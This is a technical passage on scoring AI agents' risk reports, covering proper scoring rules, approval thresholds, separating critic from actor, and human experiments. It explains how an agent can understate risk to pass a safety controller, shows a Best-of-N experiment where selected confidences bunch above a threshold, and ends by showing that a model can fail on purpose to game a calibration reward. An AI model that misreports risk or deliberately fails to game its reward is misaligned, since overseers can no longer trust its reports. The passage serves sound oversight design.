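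Suppose most decisions involve thresholds below 10%. The designer could give those thresholds a weight of 20 and keep the Brier score's weight of 2 for the rest. The integrals from Schervish's description then give

$$L_1(r) = \begin{cases} 10(1-r)^2 - 7.29 & r < 0.1 \\ (1-r)^2 & r \ge 0.1 \end{cases} \qquad L_0(r) = \begin{cases} 10r^2 & r < 0.1 \\ r^2 + 0.09 & r \ge 0.1. \end{cases}$$

This penalizes misreporting among small risks ten times as heavily and still leaves the honest report best everywhere. Multiplying only the penalty after harm, as the biased formulas above do, would not keep the honest report best everywhere.

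### Rare harms

The choice of score matters most when harm is rare. An agent that believes the risk is 1% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.0099 if it reports honestly and 0.0100 if it reports zero, a difference of only 0.0001. The table compares the extra expected penalties for three misreports. The clipped log score treats any report below 0.1% as 0.1% and any report above 99.9% as 99.9%.

| Score | Reports 0 | Reports 0.1% | Reports 5% | Largest possible penalty |
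|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.0016 | 1 |
| Extra weight below 10% | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.016 | 2.71 |
| Log score | Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.025 | Unlimited |
| Clipped log score | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 6.9 |

The log score's larger penalties don't solve the problem of learning from rare events. An agent that reports 0.1% instead of 1% gets a slightly lower penalty after every safe action and a much higher one after a harm. If the actual risk is 1%, an honest agent's average advantage over this one takes about 2,000 actions to reach twice its standard error under the Brier score, and about 1,100 under the log score. Switching to the log score makes the average advantage more than a hundred times larger, but it increases the random variation almost as much.

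The larger penalties help more when they compete with other rewards. A bonus of 0.001 for a low report would outweigh the Brier score's incentive to mention a 1% risk, but not the log score's. Multiplying the Brier score by 100 would also make its incentive larger than the bonus, but the penalty for a confident wrong report would then be up to 100.

Clipping keeps the log score's penalties finite. Winkler's floor changes only the penalty after harm, so it rewards agents for understating the smallest risks. Wu and colleagues instead clip the stated confidence before calculating either penalty. With a limit of 0.1%, every report from 0 to 0.1% gets the same penalties. The score remains proper, but it gives an agent no reason to distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.005%. The limit should therefore be below the smallest risk threshold anyone will use.

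Programmers also avoid the logarithm of zero by adding a small constant $\delta$ inside both logarithms. This changes the best report to $p - \delta(1-2p)$, or to zero if that is negative. A constant of 0.00000001 has no visible effect, but with a constant of 0.01, an agent whose honest report would be 1% does best by reporting 0.02%.

### Severity

Losing a customer database is worse than losing a cache, and a designer may want the score to reflect that. The designer can safely add a weight that is fixed before the outcome. If a payment counts ten times as much as a file search, the weight multiplies both of the payment's penalty curves by the same factor, so the best report stays the same. Training will then emphasize getting the payments right. But the weight must not depend on anything the agent reports, because an agent could lower its penalties by describing a dangerous action as minor.

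A weight that applies only after harm changes the best report. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) states that if the weight on a strictly proper score depends on the outcome, the best report is each outcome's probability multiplied by its weight, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. A designer may introduce such a weight unintentionally by multiplying the penalty by the damage done. Suppose the damage averages 5 when there is harm, and the weight is 1 otherwise. An agent that believes the risk is 10% then does best by reporting $0.5/(0.5+0.9)$, or about 36%.

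Scoring an agent only in incident reviews is an extreme way of weighting cases by their outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that this ranks forecasters the same way as giving every case without an incident a weight of zero, so an agent does best by always predicting disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, which leads people to ask whether the forecast had predicted it. Such reviews also make honest forecasters look bad. If an agent correctly reports a 10% risk of data loss for each of a hundred migrations, about ten will lose data, and people who review only those will find that the agent rated every one unlikely to fail.

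Scoring only high reports creates the opposite incentive, to underreport risk. If a team scores only reports of 20% or more, an agent that believes the risk is 30% can avoid any penalty by reporting 19%. A team that can't score every action should choose which ones to score at random, or by something it knows in advance, such as the tool involved.

The controller can also account for severity itself, so the agent only has to report a probability. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that gives each tool a fixed severity and adjusts it for the size of the action, such as the number of records affected. It multiplies the severity by the estimated probability of failure, then chooses whether to run the action, check it, try it in an isolated copy or ask a human. The controller can therefore treat two actions differently even when both have a 20% risk of failure.

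In a simulation, 7.0% of tasks under this controller had a seriously harmful failure, compared with 14.8% under a controller that had the same computing budget but ranked actions by probability alone. A simpler rule that ranked actions by probability times severity lowered this to 5.8%, but sent 45% more actions to a human. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each safeguard worked, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a real system.

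If the designer wants the agent to report the expected loss, squared error is the right penalty. If the loss is $x$, with mean $\mu$, and the agent reports $m$, the expected penalty is the variance of $x$ plus $(m-\mu)^2$, which is smallest when $m = \mu$. Suppose there is a 5% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss. The mean loss is 5, and an agent that reports 5 has an expected squared error of 475, compared with 500 for reporting 0. Under absolute error, the best report is the median, which is 0, so the agent does best by leaving out the loss.

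Squared error makes the largest losses dominate the score, and the best forecast under it is 5 for both a 5% chance of losing 100 and a certain loss of 5. To tell such cases apart, a designer can ask for the probabilities that the loss will exceed 1, 10 and 100, and apply the Brier score to each answer. For cases where the agent must report a single number, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops scores that emphasise extreme values while honest forecasts still score best on average.

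### Replacing a formula that fails

A designer can sometimes repair an existing formula instead of replacing it. In Brehmer and Gneiting's method, the designer works out the best report for each belief under that formula, and the program substitutes it for the agent's actual report. Under the cubic penalty, an agent that believes the risk is 10% does best by reporting 25%. If the program scores a report of 10% as if it were 25%, and converts every other report by the same rule, the agent can report 10%. Its expected penalty is 0.0563, the same as for reporting 25% under the original formula. The original formula now serves as a decision problem, in which the program chooses the best action given the report.

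The repair can't restore distinctions that the old formula ignored. Under absolute error, the best report is always 0 or 1, so the repaired version gives a penalty of 1 for a report on the wrong side of 50% and 0 otherwise. This version is proper but not strictly proper. Under the signed error $y-r$, the best report is always 1, so the repaired version gives every report the same penalty and is useless.

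The repair fails completely if there is no best report. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a forecaster who reports a mean and a variance, and whose penalty is the squared error divided by the reported variance. The forecaster can always lower the penalty by reporting a larger variance. If the variance has an upper limit, the repair gives ordinary squared error.

For most failing formulas, a fresh start is simpler:

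1. List the decisions that depend on the report and the costs of getting them wrong. If there is only one decision and nobody else uses the number, charge the agent the cost of that decision and set the threshold to match.
2. If people need the probability itself, use the Brier score. When small risks matter, add weight to low thresholds or use the log score with reports clipped in both curves.
3. Move the other aims out of the score. Put the relative costs of misses and false alarms into the controller's threshold, and severity into its costs or into a weight fixed in advance. Count reviewers' time as part of the cost of blocking, instead of charging the agent for high reports.
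4. Add any remaining reward that depends on the report, including anything the agent gains from approval, to the two curves and run the grid test on the total.
5. Reset every threshold that people chose while the old formula was in use. If the old formula was squared error with misses weighted three times, and the agent had learned its best reports, a report of 25% meant a belief of 10%. An operator who blocked actions above 25% should now block them above 10%.

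## When the report also decides whether the agent may act

A proper score makes honest reporting the agent's best choice only if the report doesn't affect its reward in any other way. Many systems break this condition. A controller lets an action go ahead when the reported risk is below a threshold, and the agent earns its task reward only by acting. The agent can then gain by understating the risk, even if the threshold matches the operator's costs.

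### What a false report costs

Suppose the controller approves an action if the reported risk is at most $t$ and blocks it otherwise. The agent receives a Brier penalty either way, perhaps because the system rehearses every migration on a copy of the database. Approval is worth $v$ to the agent, in the same units as the penalty. An agent with a belief $p$ above $t$ can report honestly and lose the approval, or report exactly $t$ and get it. The false report adds $(p-t)^2$ to its expected Brier penalty, so the agent does better by reporting $t$ whenever

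$$v > (p-t)^2.$$

Suppose an agent may act only if it reports a risk of 5% or less. If it believes the risk is 20%, its expected penalty is 0.16 if it reports honestly and 0.1825 if it reports 5%. Lying therefore adds 0.0225 to the expected penalty, and the agent benefits from lying whenever approval is worth more to it than that.

Approval will often be worth far more. If the agent earns one point for every task it finishes without harm, approval is worth $1-p$ to it, or 0.8 in this example. It then does best by reporting 5% whenever it believes the risk is between 5% and about 65%. The designer could keep the agent honest about a 20% risk by multiplying the Brier penalty by 36, but a 6% risk would require a factor of 9,400. With any factor, an agent that believes the risk is just above the threshold still gains by understating it.

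Under the log score, the same lie adds 0.140 to the expected penalty, about six times as much. Part of the difference is scale, since an honest report of 20% also has a larger expected penalty under the log score, 0.50 instead of 0.16. The table shows the highest belief at which an agent does best by reporting 5%.

| Value of approval | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6% | 5.3% |
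| 0.0025 | 10% | 6.6% |
| 0.0225 | 20% | 10.2% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 26% |

Under the Brier score, the range of risks that the agent misreports shrinks only with the square root of the value of approval. Cutting that value by a factor of 100, from 0.25 to 0.0025, narrows the range by a factor of 10, from 50 percentage points to 5.

### Gradual approval

A controller can also approve with a probability $A(r)$ that falls gradually as the reported risk rises. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, derive the best report for this case as well as the condition for a hard threshold. If the value of approval is small, the best report is approximately

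$$r \approx p - \frac{v\,|A'(p)|}{w(p)},$$

where $|A'(p)|$ is the steepness of the approval curve at the honest report and $w$ is the threshold weight from Schervish's description (2 for the Brier score and $1/(p(1-p))$ for the log score).

Suppose the probability of approval is 1 for reports up to 10%, then falls steadily to 0 at 30% and stays there, so the slope between those points is −5. If approval is worth 0.01, an agent that believes the risk is 20% does best by reporting 17.5% under the Brier score and about 19.2% under the log score. The choice of score matters more for small risks. If the probability of approval fell equally steeply between 0 and 1%, an agent that believes the risk is 1% would do best by reporting zero under the Brier score and about 0.95% under the log score.

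The distortion disappears only where the approval curve is flat. If the controller approves every report with the same probability, the agent has no reason to lie, but the report has no effect on the decision. The formula can also understate the distortion when the curve has a steep part some way from the honest report, because the agent's best report may then be on the far side of that steep part.

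### Detecting the distortion

Outcomes can expose false reports, but small distortions take many outcomes to detect. Lovén and colleagues prove that detecting a distortion of size $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ outcomes, if the reports are not close to 0 or 1. By the usual normal approximation, an auditor who accepts a 5% chance of each kind of error needs about 46 outcomes to tell a true risk of 20% from a reported 5%, and about 5,600 to tell 6% from 5%. A report of exactly zero takes only on the order of $1/\Delta$ outcomes to check, because a single harm refutes it.

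The reports themselves may give a faster clue. Under a hard threshold, agents with different beliefs all report the same number. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that honest reports from agents with continuously varying beliefs would not bunch at a single value, so a statistical test could detect the bunching given enough simultaneous reports. A designer who uses this test should set the threshold at an unusual number such as 4.7%, because an honest agent that rounds its reports will also often report 5%.

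### The behavioral credibility trilemma

The main theorem of Lovén and colleagues is that no agent can fully achieve three goals together if the most rewarding action is sometimes riskier than the threshold allows. *Helpfulness* requires the agent to choose the action with the highest task reward, *calibration* requires every report to equal the risk of the chosen action, and *autonomy* requires the controller to approve everything.

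The proof is that on such a task, a fully helpful agent chooses the risky action, a fully calibrated agent reports its risk, and the controller blocks the action because the reported risk is above the threshold. With a hard threshold, the agent can still achieve any two of the goals. It can choose the best action, report the risk honestly and accept the block. It can choose the best action and understate the risk. Or, if a safe enough action exists, it can choose that one and report its risk honestly.

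The impossibility theorem is less troubling than its name suggests, because a controller is supposed to block actions that are too risky. An agent that reports those risks and gets blocked is behaving as the designer intended. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's incentives, so the theorem holds even for an agent that doesn't care about approval. The practical warning comes from the two formulas for the best report, which do depend on incentives. The formulas assume that the agent knows the risk exactly while the controller doesn't, and that the designer fixes the approval rule before the agent reports.

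Lovén and colleagues define calibration as requiring each individual report to be right, and they note that the theorem fails under the usual definition, which only compares reports with average frequencies. Suppose half of an agent's actions have a 2% risk, the other half have a 12% risk, and the controller's threshold is 10%. An agent that reports 7% every time is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, so an audit based on expected calibration error would find nothing wrong. But the controller would approve every action, including those with a 12% risk.

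When understating the risk would earn the agent more reward, whether it learns to do so depends on the approval rule and on how widely its reports vary during training. With a hard threshold, lowering the report increases the Brier penalty and brings no benefit until the report reaches the threshold, so training that makes only small adjustments can stay at the honest report. If training samples a wide range of reports, some will reach the threshold and be reinforced. Lovén and colleagues prove that if reports can take any value and vary symmetrically around the honest one, in a bell-shaped or similar distribution, the average training update under the Brier score lowers the reported risk. The proof doesn't extend to every case where reports must stay between 0 and 1. In their counterexample, with an actual risk of 80% and a threshold of 30%, the average update raises the reported risk for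 some values of approval, even though the best report is 30%.

### The Best-of-N experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the predicted distortion with Best-of-N selection, in which a program samples several responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 tasks: 40 in arithmetic, 30 on facts and 30 in coding. They calculated a confidence for each response. The program then subtracted a bonus from the Brier penalty if the confidence was above a threshold, and kept the response with the lowest result. They varied the number of responses from 1 to 32 and the bonus from 0 to 4 times the weight on the Brier score, and set the threshold at 50%, 70% or 90%. With five random seeds for each combination, they tested 540 configurations, all using the same 16,000 responses.

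When the program chose among 32 responses, the largest bonus raised the average Brier penalty by 41% compared with no bonus (Cohen's $d = 1.10$, the difference divided by its standard deviation across tasks). On tasks the model usually got wrong, the distortion grew with the bonus, and the selected confidences bunched just above the threshold. At the 70% threshold, 66% of them lay within ten points above it, compared with 19% when the program had only one response. Without the bonus, choosing the best of 32 responses halved the Brier penalty ($d = 1.31$), so selection alone did not make the confidences worse.

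The largest effect size, 5.35, is the least informative. It compares how much the model overstates its confidence on hard tasks with how much it does so on easy ones. When Lovén and colleagues had the program choose responses at random, this effect rose to 6.47, while the other effects vanished. It therefore reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks, not the bonus. The researchers also acknowledge that their method of counting responses inflates the figure.

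The full experiment gave the same five positive results with Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. The effect size for the rise in Brier penalty was 0.76 with Gemma and 1.06 with Yi. The researchers had named Yi in advance as a fallback in case too many responses from another model were unreadable. They disclose that two of the five tests differ from the versions they had originally fixed.

These results show that an ordinary model's responses vary enough for a selection program to trade accuracy for approval, and how large that trade can be. They don't show that a model learns to understate risk. No model was trained on the bonus, which was written into the selection program's formula. The program also had access to the correct answers, so it could pair a wrong answer with a confidence just above the threshold. The confidences were averages of the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, not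 statements by the model. An earlier version asked the model to state its confidence, but the model stated 100% in 93% of the selected responses and 95% in the rest, which was too little variation to analyse. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training on such a reward would produce the same pattern.

### A stricter threshold

If the designer can predict the distortion, the controller can allow for it. Suppose the operator wants to approve actions with at most a 10% risk of failure, and approval is worth 0.0025 to the agent. Under the Brier score, an agent will understate a risk by up to $\sqrt{0.0025} = 0.05$ to get approval. The controller should therefore require a reported risk of at most 5%.

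| Belief | Best report | Cost of misreporting | Controller's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0 | Approve |
| 8% | 5% | 0.0009 | Approve |
| 10% | 5% or 10% | 0.0025 or 0 | Either |
| 12% | 12% | 0 | Block |

An agent that believes the risk is 12% would lose 0.0049 in expected score by reporting 5%, which is more than approval is worth. The controller therefore makes the same decisions as it would with direct access to the agents' beliefs, even though every agent that believes the risk is between 5% and 10% makes a false report. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every strictly proper score, as long as a strict enough threshold exists. The threshold depends on the score, the operator's limit and the value of approval, but not on how common risky actions are.

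Under the Brier score, the threshold for a risk limit $c$ is $c - \sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the value of approval. If $v$ is greater than $c^2$, this is negative and no such threshold exists. With a limit of 10%, approval can be worth at most 0.01. If it is worth 0.0225, agents who believe the risk is as high as 15% will report zero to get approved, so even the strictest threshold approves some agents who believe the risk is above the limit. With a limit of 1%, approval can be worth at most 0.0001, and few real task rewards are likely to be that small.

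The log score always has such a threshold, because a false report of zero risk has an unlimited expected penalty. With a limit of 1% and an approval value of 0.0025, the threshold is a reported risk of about 0.45%. If reports are clipped at 0.1%, the method works only for approval values up to about 0.014.

When no threshold is strict enough, the controller can approve less often. In the Brier example with a limit of 10% and an approval value of 0.0225, it could approve reports of zero risk 44% of the time and reject all others. The chance of approval is then worth 0.01, which equals the expected score that an agent with a 10% belief loses by reporting zero. The controller approves nobody above the limit, but it blocks 56% of the actions that it should allow. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no other rule that blocks essentially everyone above the limit does better.

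The controller can also reduce the approval probability gradually instead of using a hard cut-off. In the example with the 5% threshold, the probability could fall steadily from 1 at a reported risk of 5% to 0 at 7.5%, and the same agents would get approval. This is the gentlest slope that works, with approval falling 40 percentage points for each percentage point of reported risk. A slightly gentler slope causes little loss, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

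The main difficulty is knowing what approval is worth to the agent, which depends on its training. If the designer sets the threshold at 5% assuming approval is worth 0.0025, but it is worth 0.01, the controller will approve agents with beliefs up to 15%. If approval is worth nothing to the agent, the controller will needlessly block honest agents with beliefs between 5% and 10%. Lovén and colleagues add that when approval is worth more on some tasks than on others, a single threshold may not sort the agents correctly.

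False reports also matter if anyone else uses them. Lovén and Tarkoma give the examples of a clinician who reads a triage score, a group forecast that averages many reports, and an insurance premium based on the reported risk. A clinician who sees 5% can't tell whether the agent believed 5% or 10%, and no correction can recover which it was.

### Charging for approval

The conflict between a forecaster's score and their stake in the resulting decision predates AI agents. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park but move it to a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is too high. A weather forecaster related to the hall's owner can have a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain, even under an ordinary proper scoring rule.

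Under Boutilier's solution, the mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The deduction cancels the gain, so only the proper score is left. For an agent that values approval at $v$, the designer adds a penalty of $v$ whenever the controller approves. Lovén and Tarkoma show that, in their setting, every payment scheme that makes honest reports best is a proper score minus a penalty for approval equal to approval's value to the agent.

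This works even if the agent doesn't know the threshold in advance, since the designer can promise to deduct whatever the agent gains from the decision. Boutilier notes that keeping the threshold secret without a deduction weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. If an agent thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10%, its expected chance of approval falls steadily over that range as it reports more risk, with a slope of −10. If approval is worth 0.0025 to the agent, it will typically understate a risk in that range by 1.25 percentage points under the Brier score.

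The deduction has to be accurate. Boutilier proves that if the designer knows each possible gain to within a range of width $\delta$, and always deducts the same point in the range (such as its middle), an expert can gain at most $\delta$ by misreporting. Even a small error can distort reports near the threshold. If the threshold is 5% and the deduction is 0.0025 too small, agents with beliefs between 5% and 10% report 5%. If the deduction is 0.0025 too large, nearly every agent with a belief below 5% does best by reporting slightly more than 5%, to get blocked and avoid the deduction.

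A designer who trains the agent can put the charge into its reward. Lovén and Tarkoma study the stricter threshold instead, because an operator who uses somebody else's trained agent usually can't do that.

### Separating the reporter from the actor

Another way to remove the reporter's stake in approval is to have a different model write the risk report. In the design that Lovén and colleagues recommend, an actor chooses the action and a critic reports its risk. The designer trains the critic only on the Brier score, so approval does not increase the critic's reward. The controller uses the critic's report and ignores any number from the actor.

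The critic needs as much information about the risk as the actor has. If the actor has detected that a migration script skips a table and the critic hasn't, the critic's honest report will be too low. Small errors in the critic's reports harm the decisions more than they harm its score. Halving the errors cuts the extra Brier penalty to about a quarter, but it cuts the number of risky actions reported below the threshold only by about half. The critic must also stay separate from the actor during training. If they share parameters, updates that reward the actor for getting approval could change the critic's reports too.

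### Blocked actions have no outcome

In Boutilier's example, the mayor learns whether it rained no matter where the ceremony is held. But a blocked migration has no outcome to observe unless the system rehearses it. If the system scores only the actions that go ahead, the agent's report also determines whether the agent gets a score. This matters even to a critic with no stake in approval.

Suppose the controller blocks every action with a reported risk above 30%, and an agent believes the risk is 20%. If it reports honestly, the action goes ahead and its expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If it reports 31%, the controller blocks the action and the penalty is zero. Blocking gives a lower expected penalty for any belief strictly between 0 and 1, so an agent that only minimises its expected penalty will report a risk above 30% for every such action, and the controller will block them all.

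Rewarding the agent with one minus the Brier penalty, as Hathidara did in training, reverses the incentive. The agent that believes the risk is 20% now expects a reward of 0.84 if it reports honestly and nothing if the controller blocks the action. But an agent that believes the risk is 80% expects 0.59 if it reports 30%, and nothing if it reports honestly and is blocked. Even an agent certain that the action will cause harm expects 0.51 if it reports 30%.

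A bonus between these extremes makes honest reports best. It equals the expected Brier penalty of an honest report at the threshold, $t(1-t)$, which is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ here. The table shows the best report for several bonuses, given for each action that goes ahead.

| Bonus | Belief 5% | Belief 20% | Belief 40% | Belief 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 30% | Over 30% | Over 30% | Over 30% |
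| 0.10 | 5% | Over 30% | Over 30% | Over 30% |
| 0.21 | 5% | 20% | Over 30% | Over 30% |
| 0.30 | 5% | 20% | 30% | Over 30% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

Any value the agent itself places on approval counts towards the bonus. If the agent values approval at 0.05, the designer should add only 0.16. If it values approval at 0.5, the designer should subtract 0.29 from the score for each action that goes ahead. With the correct total, the score is proper but not strictly proper. An agent that believes the risk is 40% has no reason to report 40% instead of 90%, because the controller blocks the action either way and there will be no outcome to score the report against.

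Filling in the missing outcomes makes things worse. If the program records every blocked action as harmless, an agent can report just over 30% and receive a penalty of about 0.09. That is less than the expected penalty for an honest report when the agent believes the risk is between 10% and 30%, so the controller blocks actions that it should approve. If the program records every blocked action as a harm, the agent can report 100% every time and receive no penalty.

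Missing outcomes also prevent an honest agent from correcting its mistakes. If the agent believes a safe kind of migration has a 40% risk, the controller blocks it every time, and the agent never sees the successful migrations that would lower its estimate.

### Running some blocked actions

The same problem appeared in proposals for *decision markets*, where experts forecast the results of several actions and a decision-maker then chooses one of the actions. Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 to score only the forecasts for the chosen action. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this scoring rule could reward lying.

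*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast of the chosen investment. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, where the expert has improved nothing, and pays nothing on average. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, which the expert believes is the worse investment, and the expert expects a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

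Chen and colleagues' fix gives every action some chance of going ahead. The controller must also divide the score by that chance. Suppose it runs 2% of the migrations it would otherwise block, chosen at random, and multiplies their penalties by 50. An agent that believes the risk is 20% but reports 31% then has an expected penalty of $0.02 \times 50 \times 0.1721 = 0.1721$, compared with 0.16 for an honest report. Without the multiplication, the inflated report's expected penalty would be only about 0.003.

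This makes the score strictly proper at every level of risk, including the risks that the controller normally blocks. But the controller must then sometimes run actions that the agent has warned about, and an occasional penalty of up to 50 makes training noisier. The controller can reduce the danger by running these actions on a copy of the data, if the copy behaves enough like the original. A low report still raises the chance of approval from 2% to 100%, so an agent that values approval still has a reason to under-report risk. Such an agent needs a charge or a separate reporter as well as randomisation.

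*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random decisions by asking experts to forecast something observable related to each action's consequences. A migration agent could predict whether an automated check will find missing records in a test copy, and the system could run that check whether or not the controller approves the migration. Every forecast then gets a score, and the controller never has to run an action it considers too risky. The controller still has to convert the forecast about the check into a risk of real data loss, and an error in that conversion won't affect the agent's score.

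## What people and models do when rewarded by these formulas

The best report under a formula is only a prediction about behaviour. Economists have tested these predictions by paying people for probability forecasts, and AI researchers have trained language models on similar rewards. People and models often shift their reports in the direction a formula rewards, but many stop well short of the best report. People can also distort their reports even under a sound formula.

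### People paid by a linear score

The simplest way to pay a forecaster is in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. Economists call this the linear score. It creates the same incentives as absolute error, so someone who wants the highest average payment should always forecast 0 or 100%.

Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, tested whether people give the forecasts that pay best under a formula. They first screened for volunteers with linear utility, who value every extra dollar equally, because the theory's prediction can fail for other people. Over many rounds, these volunteers' forecasts fitted the theory, but inexperienced forecasters did not always exploit the formula in the early rounds. A short trial can therefore make a faulty formula look safe because nobody has yet found the report that pays best.

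Palfrey and Wang (2009) compared three scores in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*. Their 48 student participants watched records of an earlier experiment in which pairs of players repeatedly chose red or green. Before each of 35 choices, the students forecast the probability that a player would choose green. A third earned money by the linear score, a third by a quadratic score (the Brier score as a reward) and a third by the log score. Since the log score can require unlimited payments, all forecasts had to lie between 10% and 90%.

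| Score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% | Forecasts at the 10% or 90% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.4 points | 33.2% |
| Quadratic | 16.4 points | 19.6% |
| Log | 10.2 points | 2.5% |

The linear score produced the most extreme forecasts, as the theory predicts, but they were nearly useless. Players chose green after 53% of the forecasts that gave it a 10% chance, and after only 37% of those that gave it a 90% chance. Palfrey and Wang fitted a line relating outcomes to forecasts, and its slope was about 0.3 under both proper scores and −0.17 under the linear score. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would give a slope of 1, so forecasts were poorly calibrated even under the proper scores.

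Two results don't fit the simple theory. Under the linear score, students should have forecast one of the limits unless they thought red and green equally likely, but only a third of the forecasts were at a limit. The quadratic and log scores both reward honesty, so they should have produced the same forecasts, but the quadratic forecasts were about 60% further from the middle. Attitudes to risk could explain part of both results.

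### Risk aversion and payment by lottery

Under Palfrey and Wang's linear score, a forecast of 90% paid 90 cents if it was right and 10 cents if it was wrong, while a forecast of 50% paid 50 cents either way. A student who thought green had a 60% chance would expect to earn 58 cents from the 90% forecast, but a cautious student might prefer the certain 50 cents.

Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) point out in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* that if someone's utility is the logarithm of the payment, so that each doubling is worth the same to them, the linear score gives them exactly the same incentives as the log score. They do best by forecasting honestly, even though the linear score would push a risk-neutral person to forecast 0 or 100%.

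The quadratic score has the opposite problem, since it rewards honesty only from people who are neutral about risk. Suppose a person with belief $p$ earns $1-(r-y)^2$ dollars and has a utility function $u$. Setting the slope of their expected utility to zero gives

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{u'\bigl(1-(1-r)^2\bigr)}{u'\bigl(1-r^2\bigr)}.$$

The last fraction compares the value of an extra dollar after harm with its value after no harm. For a risk-neutral person it is 1, so the best report is $p$. A risk-averse person who believes harm is unlikely earns less when it happens, so an extra dollar is worth more to them then and the fraction is above 1. This pulls the report towards 50%. If utility is the square root of the payment, a person who believes the risk is 10% does best by reporting about 17%.

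Smaller payments don't reliably solve this. According to Schlag and colleagues, Armantier and Treich proved that smaller payments reduce the distortion only if people's relative risk aversion increases with the amount at stake. In Armantier and Treich's experiment, lower payments did come with less distortion.

A better-founded remedy is to use the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. If the prize is $8, a score of 0.84 gives an 84% chance of winning it. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing should want the highest chance, whatever their attitude to risk. Economists call the quadratic version the *binarized scoring rule*. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) reports evidence that people paid this way behave as if their utility were linear.

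Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so a trained model doesn't need a lottery to make it risk-neutral. The closest counterpart to human risk aversion is a transformation that training software applies to the rewards before using them, such as dividing them by a group's standard deviation.

### People who distort their reports under a sound rule

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized rule on a question with a known answer. A computer told participants the probability that it would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, and participants then reported that probability. The next table shows the chance of winning $8 for several reports when the probability of red is 80%.

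| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz and colleagues told all participants that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the chances of winning with red and with blue for any report they considered. This group reported the wrong probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for another group of 60 who didn't see these figures. When the correct probability wasn't 50%, the gap was larger, at 52.8% versus 20.3%. The first group's false reports were off by 17 points on average and tended to be closer to 50% than the correct probability was.

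Other groups confirmed that the figures caused the problem. When participants learned their chances of winning only from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Adding a tool that calculated the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5%, still above the rate for people who saw no figures.

Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, since participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. A likelier explanation is that a false report only slightly lowers the overall chance of winning. Reporting 70% instead of a true 80% lowers it by one percentage point, which is the same $(r-p)^2$ that makes the Brier score's penalty for small lies so light. It also raises the chance of winning with the blue urn by 15 points, and a person who looks at the two columns separately may think the change worthwhile.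 One participant wrote that keeping both chances at 75% was "my best chance of making the most money".

These distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more overconfident than women. They found the same difference when participants didn't see the detailed incentives, but not when they did. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. A designer who asks human reviewers for risk estimates should therefore tell them that honesty pays best and leave out the table of payments.

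### Why a model may fail on purpose

The people in the urn experiment could not affect which urn the computer picked, but a language model that answers a question and states its confidence does affect whether the answer is right. It can therefore also improve its score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and predicting that it will be wrong.

For the rest of this discussion of trained models, $p$ is the chance that the model's answer is right, $c$ is its stated confidence unless the report is explicitly a risk, and a higher reward is better. Suppose the only reward is minus the Brier score. An honest model then expects a reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is highest, at zero, when $p$ is 0 or 1. The model usually can't be certain of answering a hard question correctly, but it can always get the highest reward by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0.

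Adding one point for a right answer removes this incentive. The expected reward for an honest model is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving its best answer. But suppose the designer wants to emphasize calibration and doubles the weight on the Brier score. The expected reward becomes

$$p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p.$$

The expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever the chance of success is below one half. A model that fails on purpose and says so gets zero, so it now earns more by giving up on every question it would probably get wrong. The loss from trying is greatest at a 25% chance of success, where the expected reward is −0.125.

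| Reward | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.9$ |
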